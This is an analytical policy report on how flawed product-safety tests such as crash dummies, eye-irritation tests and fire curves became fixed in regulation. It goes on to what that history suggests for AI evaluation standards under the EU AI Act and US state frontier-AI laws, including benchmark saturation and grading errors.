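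Changing the tests quickly also makes the limits less reliable. Euro NCAP adopted the THOR dummy before there were reliable injury risk curves for its chest, and based the chest limits largely on how stiff its ribs are compared with the Hybrid III's. That seems reasonable for a rating, because a manufacturer loses only some points if a limit is slightly wrong, and Euro NCAP can correct the limit three years later.

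Manufacturers also have to pay for redesigns. A carmaker can adjust a belt or some software fairly cheaply, but changing the body structure may mean new tooling, and a model launched in 2026 may still be on sale when the 2029 protocols arrive. A published timetable lets engineers plan for those changes. Euro NCAP also phases in some requirements. In 2026 and 2027, a car needs 7 points for its child-seat fittings to avoid a deduction, and from 2028 it needs 8. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers in the United States, wants NHTSA to hold expert workshops before changing its tests and to consider simulation as an alternative to physical crash tests.

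Rating organisations influence cars without the checks that apply to a regulator. Chrysler and its rivals could challenge NHTSA's first dummy in court in 1972, but a manufacturer that dislikes a Euro NCAP protocol can mostly only argue or accept fewer stars. The 2026 rules reward physical buttons for common functions, partly because consumer feedback suggests that buttons reduce distraction. Buttons may well do so, but no parliament voted on the change, which could alter the dashboards of most new cars in Europe.

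Industry also has a say in the tests. Ellway's co-authors on the 2026 protocols include employees of Volvo Cars and of Joyson Safety Systems, which makes airbags and seat belts. Their expertise is hard to find elsewhere, but a company that sells adaptive belts will benefit if the ratings reward them.

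## Do old tests keep better ones out, and what gets them replaced?

Euro NCAP plans to revise its crash tests every three years, while laboratories still test walls against a fire curve from 1918. An old test could cause such a delay by discouraging researchers from developing a better one, stopping regulators from adopting one that already exists, or leading manufacturers to design worse products. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

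There is little sign that old tests stop researchers from developing new ones. NHTSA began researching more advanced dummies when it adopted the Hybrid III. Burton published the isolated eye test in the same year that the OECD adopted the rabbit test. Volvo was running a small overlap crash test more than twenty years before IIHS introduced one. But old tests affect which new ones researchers work on. Prinsen's team chose chicken eyes partly because they resemble rabbit eyes, and cosmetics companies had more reason to pay for research once the EU set dates for banning animal tests. These cases also leave out any tests that nobody tried to invent.

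The claim about adoption has better support. Regulators judged the isolated eye test by how well it matched results from rabbits, and NHTSA has not finished its rule on THOR, although it tentatively judged the dummy good enough in 2023. But the old tests explain only part of these delays, because engineers and toxicologists spent much of the time fixing real faults in the new tests.

The effect on products varies most. Cigarette makers put holes in filters and furniture makers added flame retardants to foam because of the tests, but child seats did about as well on a modern bench as on the old one. Manufacturers can go further than a test requires, as they did when they improved front seat belts without a federal rule requiring it.

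### How long did replacement take?

The lag in this table runs from the year a workable alternative existed to the year regulators adopted it, or to 2026 if they have not. A question mark means the date is disputed or uncertain.

| Old test | Codified | Flaw documented | Workable alternative | Alternative adopted | Lag | Locked in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy cylinder, US | 1979 | By 2010 | Disputed | No | Unknown | Probably not |
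| Hybrid II dummy, US | 1973 | Unclear | 1976 | 1986 as an option, 1997 as a requirement | 10 or 21 years | Unproven |
| Hybrid III frontal dummy, US | 1986 | By 2001? | 2023? | No | 3 years so far? | Mildly, since 2023 |
| Average man standing in for average woman, US | 1973 | By 2003 | 2023? | No | 3 years so far? | Unproven |
| Straight-line motorcycle helmet test, US | 1973 | 1943 | 2021? | No | 5 years so far? | Probably |
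| Classic LD50 | 1981 | Unclear | By 2001 | 2002, when the OECD deleted the old test | At least 1 year | No |
| Rabbit eye test | 1961 | 1971 | 1981? | 2009 to 2022, in stages | 28 to 41 years? | Partly |
| Standard fire curve | 1918 | 1928 | 1970s? | Only as an option | About 50 years so far? | Yes, mostly harmlessly |
| Child-seat bench, US | 2003 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023, compulsory in 2026 | 3 or 6 years | No |
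| Cigarette machine, US | 1967 | 2001? | None agreed | Test withdrawn in 2008 | None | No |
| Cigarette machine, EU | 2014 | 2001? | By 2018? | No | 8 years so far? | Probably |
| Foam flame test, California | 1975 | 2012? | 2013 | 2015 | 2 years | No |

The longest lags depend heavily on when the alternative became workable. Regulators took 28 years to accept the isolated eye test even for severe irritants if it was workable when Burton published it in 1981, but three years if it became workable only when the American reviewers endorsed it for that purpose in 2006. THOR's lag would grow from three years to 25 if the 2001 version had been good enough, which it probably wasn't.

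Some flaws were known before regulators wrote the test. Thirty years before the American motorcycle helmet test took its present form, Holbourn argued that rotation injures the brain. The review that found no health benefit from changes in cigarette design came out thirteen years before the EU's current tobacco directive.

The first condition for lock-in is that the old test has a flaw that matters in practice, and several rows don't meet it. The old child-seat bench gave much the same results as its replacement. The main objection to the LD50 was the number of animals it killed, not wrong labels on chemicals. General Motors built a better dummy than the Hybrid II, but that doesn't show that tests using the Hybrid II passed dangerous cars.

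Other tests in the table had no workable alternative. Scientists had not agreed on a new cigarette test when the FTC withdrew the old one, and the average-sized female dummy of 2023 still needs validation. California replaced its foam test soon after it had a new one. The toy cylinder doesn't show an old test keeping out a better one, because CPSC reviewed it and kept it mainly on its merits.

That leaves five of the twelve tests that can reasonably be called locked in: the Hybrid III, the motorcycle helmet test, the rabbit eye test, the fire curve and the European cigarette machine. Each case has caveats, and the fire curve does little harm except with timber.

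### The tests that did not last

These cases can't show how often lock-in happens, because they are well known partly for having lasted so long. Suppose regulators write ten flawed tests a year and replace five after two years and the other five after forty. At any one time, 10 of the short-lived tests and 200 of the long-lived ones are in force. Long-lived tests therefore make up about 95 percent of the flawed tests in use, even though regulators replace half of all flawed tests after two years.

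Some flawed tests did change quickly. NHTSA proposed its first dummy specification in 1970 and adopted a new one in 1973, after a 1972 court ruling forced it to. IIHS, which did not need anyone's permission, began rating the passenger's side of cars a year after it found that many manufacturers had neglected it. California replaced its foam test less than three years after the governor ordered a revision.

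A fair sample would include every test adopted in a given period, whether or not it lasted. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) comes closer to this by reviewing 26 federal vehicle standards, which Kahane selected for their associated technologies rather than their age. It lists an upgrade of the fuel-system crash tests in 1976 to 1978 and the next in 2005 to 2009. Gaps of decades therefore occur outside the famous cases too, although the list doesn't show whether the fuel-system tests had a serious flaw in the meantime.

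### Do standards hold back innovation?

Economists have studied how standards affect innovation across many firms, which avoids relying on famous cases. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) used a German survey to compare how formal standards and government regulation relate to innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for its effort. In markets with little uncertainty, formal standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. In very uncertain markets, both relationships were reversed.

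This result is hard to apply to safety tests. When an agency incorporates a private standard by reference, the test becomes both a formal standard and a regulation, and Blind and colleagues found that the two have opposite effects. A firm can also innovate efficiently without making its products safer.

Later research is just as mixed. *Standards and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam, 2025), a review commissioned by the British innovation agency Innovate UK, concludes that standards generally encourage small improvements but can discourage radical ones. Rules on cleaner production seem to promote innovation, while rules on emissions may inhibit it. International standards are associated with more research and patenting, but national ones may slow innovation. Most of the studies reviewed cover mature industries. The review also still gives QWERTY and VHS as classic examples of path dependence,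 although Liebowitz and Margolis dispute both.

Foucart and Li, in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, discuss a theory closer to the problem of old tests. In this theory, a standard helps the current technology spread faster but can also keep it in use for too long by discouraging investment in its successor. If so, the timing of a standard matters a great deal. Yet *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* reports that nobody had systematically studied how timing affects innovation. The research therefore does not clearly show whether regulators write their first tests too early.

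### What flawed tests achieved

Early tests also did a lot of good. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States between 1968 and 2019. They attribute 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to federal standards and the rest to manufacturers who adopted the technologies voluntarily. In its press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA credits the standards with all 860,000.

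The technologies cost about $1 trillion over the period, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. Simons and colleagues value the benefits at $3.7 trillion if they count only the economic losses avoided, such as medical bills and lost work, and at $17.3 trillion if they also count the quality of life preserved.

To estimate lives saved, Kahane combined separate studies of each technology. In frontal crashes between vehicles, steering columns that absorb energy cut drivers' deaths by 12.1 percent, lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, and airbags cut what was left by 25.3 percent. If 1,000 drivers would have died without any of these, the number who die with all three is

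$$1{,}000\times(1-0.121)\times(1-0.42)\times(1-0.253)\approx381$$

His model starts with actual deaths and estimates how many there would have been in cars without the technologies. He estimated that the technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* lists 329,715 for seat belts, more than for all the other technologies combined, and 79,989 for the steering columns.

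Seat belts show how much a crude test can achieve. Standard 209 tested the webbing without measuring what would happen to a person in a crash, but belts work well, and requiring them put them in every car. The test accounts for only part of this success, because belts saved far more people once drivers used them. Belt use rose from less than 15 percent in 1983 to more than 80 percent by 2007, helped by state laws.

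These estimates compare cars that have safety technologies with cars that don't. They can't be used to work out how many more people would have lived if regulators had used better tests, so lock-in may still be very harmful. But they do suggest that waiting for a perfect test can be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawed test would prevent 100 deaths a year starting now, and that a better one, ready in ten years, would prevent 130 a year. Waiting for the better test would mean 1,000 more deaths over those ten years. Adopting the flawed test would mean 30 more deaths for every year that it delays the better one past year ten, so it is the right choice unless that delay exceeds 33 years.

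### Ways to replace a test

The least disruptive way to introduce a new test is to let manufacturers choose between it and the old one. Laboratories can gain experience with the new test before they give up their old equipment. But a company whose products do better in the old test will keep using it, and the Hybrid III crash-test dummy was optional for eleven years before NHTSA required it. An end date for the old test would solve this. Under NHTSA's new child-seat rule, the test with only a lap belt expires in September 2029.

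An equivalence clause lets a manufacturer use another method that shows the product is just as safe. European product law and English building law allow this, but most companies follow the standard method because it is easier than arguing their case. The clause is more useful if the regulator decides in advance what counts as equivalent. NHTSA (2026) did this for cars certified under the frontal crash standard. Its test of how far a steering column moves backwards in a crash no longer applies to those cars, and their manufacturers don't have to argue for equivalence.

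Scheduled reviews keep a regulator from forgetting a test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would make NHTSA review its vehicle standards every four years and identify possible reforms, according to the law firm Covington (2026). But identifying a reform is much easier than completing one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that its predecessors answered a similar review in 2017, and it repeats many of the same requests in its 2026 comments. Euro NCAP's reviews matter more because it has committed to changing the tests as well as reviewing them.

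Rival ratings are usually the fastest way to get a new test into use, as the IIHS small overlap test showed. They also let regulators see how a test performs before requiring it. But a rating can't keep the worst products off the market, and it has little effect if buyers ignore it. It also doesn't change the legal test, so THOR's use in European ratings did not add it to American rules.

Legislators can order a regulator to act, but the regulator still has to do the work. NHTSA missed Congress's deadline for the child-seat bench by about seven years. The *Tire Safety Modernization Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Wicker and Warnock, would give the Secretary of Transportation one year to remove outdated tyre tests from a federal standard. That deadline may be more realistic, since deleting a test takes less work than developing one. Legislation can also lock in a new test, because changing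 a test written into law may require another act of Congress.

A regulator can also ban or withdraw a test. The OECD withdrew the classic LD50, and the EU banned animal tests for cosmetics. A ban makes most sense when the test itself does harm, as animal tests do, or when its results mislead people, as cigarette readings did. If the test still catches dangerous products, withdrawing it before a replacement is ready puts people at risk. It is safer to adopt the new test first as a rating or an option, and then set a date for ending the old one.

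### Removing tests without replacing them

In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public to identify "vestigial" requirements and test procedures. Its notice in the Federal Register compares them to the appendix and wisdom teeth, which may once have been useful but can now cause harm. The agency wanted examples of rules that do any of the following:

- require hardware that better technology has superseded
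- use tests that don't suit new designs, such as cars without manual controls
- impose costs without a measurable increase in real-world safety
- keep out new safety technology by favouring an older kind

NHTSA received nearly forty comments, according to Covington. In June it also published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text, but it had proposed those in 2025, before it asked about vestigial rules.

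Some of these deletions are harmless. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026) removes an old roof strength standard that has an upgraded successor. But even unused text can be hard to delete. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 214; Side Impact Protection* (2026) keeps a paragraph about a dummy because another standard refers to that paragraph, although carmakers say nobody uses the dummy in compliance tests any more.

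Deleting a test is riskier when no other test covers the hazard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants NHTSA to drop the frontal crash tests with unbelted dummies, or to offer alternatives that account for technology such as seat belt assurance systems, which are meant to make people buckle up. It argues that removing obsolete requirements lets engineers concentrate on bigger risks, which is reasonable if the requirements are obsolete. But belt use levelled off at around 90 percent by 2019, so about one person in ten still travels without a belt. Dropping the unbelted tests without a substitute could leave those people with less protection.

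Requiring a measurable increase in safety can also count against useful rules whose benefits nobody has measured yet. The Alliance lists the automatic emergency braking standard as failing this criterion, but the standard won't be compulsory until at least 2029 and so has had little chance to produce results. The Alliance also lists the upgraded standard for head restraints, whose effect NHTSA had not yet evaluated when Kahane wrote in 2015.

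A 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one, which adds to the risk that they will delete old tests without replacing them. Deleting a test counts toward that target, but replacing it with a better one may count as a new regulation and require ten more deregulatory actions. NHTSA could reduce this risk by citing, for each test it deletes, either another test that covers the same hazard or evidence that the hazard no longer exists.

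## How could AI tests become fixed in law and standards?

NHTSA is looking for old tests to delete, but governments that regulate AI have written hardly any tests so far. Most AI laws set out what a developer must achieve or publish and leave the choice of test to someone else. In the European Union, a private standards committee makes part of that choice, and its documents can gain legal force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models mostly choose their own tests, both in Europe and in the American states that regulate these models.

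### From the AI Act to a cited standard

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in some products that other EU laws already cover, such as lifts. Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Their wording is broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no number and no way of measuring it.

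A standard turns wording like this into something an engineer can check. It gains legal force in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write standards on particular subjects.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts them.
3. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to public comment, in what they call an enquiry, and normally then hold a formal vote of their national members.
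4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
5. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The European Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. The Commission lists ten subjects for these standards, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated in October 2026.

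ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Seven European Commission officials follow the committee's work and advise on the law, but they don't draft or vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard fits the law. The committee would therefore design any test of AI systems that entered European law by this route.

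Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21, according to a survey of its members. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the membership list doesn't show whom each expert works for. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

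The EU pays some groups to represent people who would otherwise be absent from standards work. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC receives €366,000, for work on standards of all kinds. Most of the people at risk from old car or helmet tests had less support than this. Even so, the groups told the Commission that long procedures and the cost of taking part limit their work.

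The Commission assesses standards using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, the tests in a standard should be reproducible and appropriate, so that a firm can demonstrate compliance in an "objectively verifiable manner", and the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices. An assessor can judge fairly quickly whether a procedure is precise enough to repeat, but only the word "appropriate" covers whether it predicts harm outside the laboratory. American car safety law has a similar imbalance.

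The Commission ruled that an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, was unsuitable because its idea of risk and its overall purpose differed from the Act's. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

### What a firm must show if it departs from the standard

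If a firm follows a cited standard, an authority that doubts its system has to prove that the system breaks the rules. If the firm departs from the standard, Annex IV of the Act requires its technical documentation to describe in detail the other solutions it used to meet the requirements.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has used a standard. But under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has written in their place. Otherwise an outside body must do it. A face recognition company with a test it believes is better than the official one can therefore add its own test with little legal consequence, but it must pay for an outside assessment if it drops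 the official one.

Only the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. A researcher who finds a flaw, or a person harmed by a flawed system, would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object. They can read the standard, because in a 2024 case brought by Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover working drafts or minutes, so most outsiders first see a test when it reaches the public enquiry.

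JTC 21 can also revise its own standards. But the Commission cites a dated edition, so a better edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it too. American agencies face much the same delay when they incorporate a private standard by reference.

Article 41 allows the Commission to bypass the committee and write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

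### A standard for managers

CEN and CENELEC have finished one of the standards that the Commission requested, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, they adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable on October 14, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the standard's citation on October 19, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

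The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures and responsibilities covering matters such as design, data, testing and what the firm does after a sale. The standard does not specify how to test a model and has no fixed set of questions or pass mark, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that it "changes everything". If the car rules worked this way, they would require a manufacturer to have a sound procedure for crash testing but let it choose the dummy, the wall and the speed.

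Two firms could both comply with EN 18286 even if one tested its systems much better than the other. But a duty to plan, record and review tests won't become obsolete when the systems change. It doesn't specify a particular test, so it can't produce the kind of lock-in seen with the Hybrid III or the rabbit eye test.

The remaining standards were still in development in October 2026, and the ones most likely to contain tests are among them. The ETUC newsletter gives their position in December 2025. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's quality portal, lists the main drafts as of July 2026:

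| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Part 2 of prEN 18229, due for enquiry in February 2026 | Not on the list; Part 2 is now about transparency |
| Accuracy of computer vision | Working draft, prEN 18281 | Still a draft |
| Cybersecurity | Undergoing a complete rewrite after Commission criticism | Still a draft, prEN 18282 |
| Bias | Working draft expected soon | Still a draft, prEN 18283 |

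The Luxembourg list includes only major standards, so the committee may have moved the work on accuracy and robustness to another document rather than abandoned it. Either way, Europe has no cited standard for measuring whether a high-risk system is accurate or robust enough.

The computer vision draft comes closest to a codified test. ETUC describes it as defining evaluation methods and giving guidance on how to select, use and interpret them. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 23282, does the same for systems that process language. Both drafts seem to offer a choice of methods rather than a single test with a pass mark. This makes them easier to keep current, because firms can stop using a bad method without waiting for a new edition. But a firm that wants to avoid arguments will choose whichever method authorities have accepted before, and after a few years most firms may be using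 the same one.

### Faster drafting

By October 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their usual procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the wider working groups gave final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national members would skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

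Postponing the comments is riskier than skipping a vote, which saves time without necessarily making a standard worse. Someone may point out during the enquiry that a test passes unsafe systems, and CEN and CENELEC could still publish the test unchanged. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard. If the Commission did cite it, a known flaw would have legal force from the start and would stay until a second edition had gone through drafting, enquiry, assessment and citation.

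For EN 18286, the later stages took almost nine months, from the close of the enquiry on January 22, 2026, to the date the citation took effect. At the same pace, a correction would take at least that long, plus the time the committee needed to write it.

### Later deadlines

The EU also gave the committee more time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026 and names the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules:

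| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. A company that disliked the rules could then have delayed them by holding up the committee. The final law sets fixed dates, which removes that reason to stall but puts the committee under pressure to finish. If a standard on accuracy moved at the pace of EN 18286, it would have to complete its enquiry by about mid-March 2027 for the Commission to cite it by December 2, 2027. A citation that late would leave firms no time to prepare before the rules applied.

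Each extra month of delay also allows more systems to avoid the requirements. If a provider has lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the rules start, it can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Software changes often, so many systems may not stay exempt for long, but the exemption also gives firms a reason to leave old designs alone.

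### Should the committee hurry?

The best argument for setting standards quickly is that the requirements are hard to apply without them. Each provider must decide for itself what an "appropriate level" of accuracy means, and authorities in different countries may disagree with it and with one another. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to build its own case, but a small one may have to guess. The people the rules are meant to protect have also waited longer because the standards were late. The history of seat belts suggests that a crude requirement can do a lot of good while engineers work on a better one.

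The argument for waiting is that AI changes much faster than cars or walls. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and the first high-risk rules will apply more than four and a half years later, so a test that seemed sensible when drafting began could be out of date before anyone has to pass it.

An early test would also become harder to remove as other standards came to depend on it. The Digital Omnibus calls for further standards to help firms that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. These should build on the harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. Makers of AI-enabled machinery may rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own. If JTC 21 changed a test of robustness, the committees for several kinds of product might have to change their standards too. David found that typewriters and typists depended on each other in a similar way.

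How quickly the committee should act depends on what the standard contains. A rule that firms must keep records or name someone responsible for testing will probably do little harm if it is slightly wrong, so waiting would gain little. A fixed set of test questions with a pass mark is much more likely to become obsolete, and developers can design their systems specifically to pass it. If the committee adopts such a test, it would be safer to set an end date at the start, as NHTSA did for its lap-belt test of child seats.

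### Rules that name no test

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and high-risk systems. Harmonised standards could give providers of general-purpose models a presumption of conformity too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead. They can rely on the code to show that they meet their obligations, but it gives no presumption of conformity. Providers that don't follow the code have to show that they comply by other adequate means, so they still have a reason to follow it, though a weaker one than a standard would give.

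For the most capable models, the code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations. It mentions several kinds, including sets of questions, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark.

The American state laws leave even more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and must review the framework at least once a year.

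New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

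These rules avoid the most obvious kind of lock-in. If researchers show that an evaluation is misleading, a developer can replace it without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee. But the public will find the results hard to compare, and a developer can choose tests on which its own models do well. Philip Morris warned of something similar when the FTC withdrew its cigarette test, though the company had its own reasons to want the test kept.

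### Could best practice become a fixed test anyway?

AI tests could become fixed in law and standards because "best practice" and "state of the art" partly mean whatever the leading developers do. Suppose that four of the five largest developers use the same set of questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody will ask the fifth why it uses that test too, but if it uses a new one that it considers better, it has to explain the choice to regulators, and perhaps to a court after an accident. Even a developer that doubts the shared test therefore has reason to keep using it. Similarly, most building designers in England follow the official fire-resistance tables, although these are only guidance.

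Official guidance can have the same effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the code's commitments, on who at a company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. It compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist is not law and covers job roles rather than model tests, but a provider that wants to avoid trouble has a reason to follow it. The Commission could publish a similar checklist for evaluations.

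An informal test should still be easier to replace than one in a regulation. One respected developer can adopt a better method and publish the results, and its competitors may then have to explain why they haven't done the same. The phrase "state of the art" would then support using the new test. California's yearly reviews give developers a regular chance to switch, though they can review their frameworks without changing the tests.

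The Illinois audits could either expose outdated tests or entrench them. An auditor who understands evaluations might report that a test is no longer informative. But auditors also need criteria that they can apply to several companies and defend if challenged. The easiest way to get such criteria is to write down what developers already do and check for it every year.

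## What do the product cases predict for AI evaluations?

If auditors or standards committees wrote today's AI evaluations into their rules, they would codify many faults that researchers have already documented. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts or tasks with a method for scoring a model's answers. They recorded which risks each benchmark covers, how it measures them and how it connects the score to harm outside the test:

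| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only risks that researchers already understand | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes between levels of harm | 36 | 17% |

Some of these features are defensible. Fixed prompts make results comparable, as a fixed speed does in a crash test. But a pass-or-fail rate counts a rude reply and usable instructions for making a poison as one failure each. It also takes no account of how often people ask for dangerous things. If a service handles $N$ conversations a day, a share $p$ of them contain a dangerous request, and the model answers a share $f$ of those requests harmfully, the expected number of harmful answers a day is

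$$H = N \times p \times f$$

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and its model gives harmful answers to 5 percent of dangerous requests. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous request, the model gives 50 harmful answers a day. If one in 1,000 does, it gives 500. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, which is why Yu and colleagues want evaluators to combine scores with data on real use.

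Data on what happens after AI systems are released are scarce. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with the system. They want developers to use what happens after release to correct early tests. For example, if a model writes code that works but users often misunderstand it, developers should start testing whether the code is easy to read. Car regulators can correct tests this way because they have decades of accident records. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 NIST report that found methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still underdeveloped. People may therefore take longer to notice a flaw in an AI test than to fix it.

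### From 8 to 74 percent in under two years

By the start of 2025, leading models were scoring above 90 percent on popular tests of academic knowledge, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded with a much harder exam, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues meant to be the last of its kind (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 8 percent, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The use of tools means the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain such a large gain.

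The exam measures knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but a regulator might still use a test like this to decide which models need extra safeguards. Suppose that in early 2025 it had set the threshold at 30 percent. No model would have reached it. By November 2026, every model with an exam score in Anthropic's comparison would have exceeded the threshold, and the lowest score was 57.2 percent. Perhaps all of them do need extra safeguards, but the regulator would have been right by luck, because nobody in 2025 knew how a score of 30 percent related to danger.

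A minimum score, by contrast, would have become easier to meet over time. If the regulator had required at least 8 percent as proof of competence, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have failed, since it scored 2.7 percent in the early results that Neuroscience News lists. The requirement would now be as undemanding as the 400 g limit for American motorcycle helmets.

The exam also contains mistakes. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the marking of 202 of the exam's physics questions. The original marking had rejected 98 of the model's answers. The experts attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. The model's corrected score on the 116 questions without known errors is about 93 percent, compared with 51 percent under the original marking of all 202. Someone who answered every question correctly would have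 scored at most 57 percent under the original marking, so a model could have met a regulator's pass mark of 60 percent for physics only by giving some wrong answers that matched the answer key.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied ageing across 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer tell the leading models apart, and measure this with an index:

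$$S = e^{-R^2} \qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43 percent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

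The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For an invented test of 2,500 questions on which the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 88 percent, their method gives an index of 0.90, or almost complete saturation. Counting all 2,500 questions gives an index below 0.01. Both methods put the benchmarks in nearly the same order, so the study is better evidence about which tests are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

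Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark.

### What carries over from products

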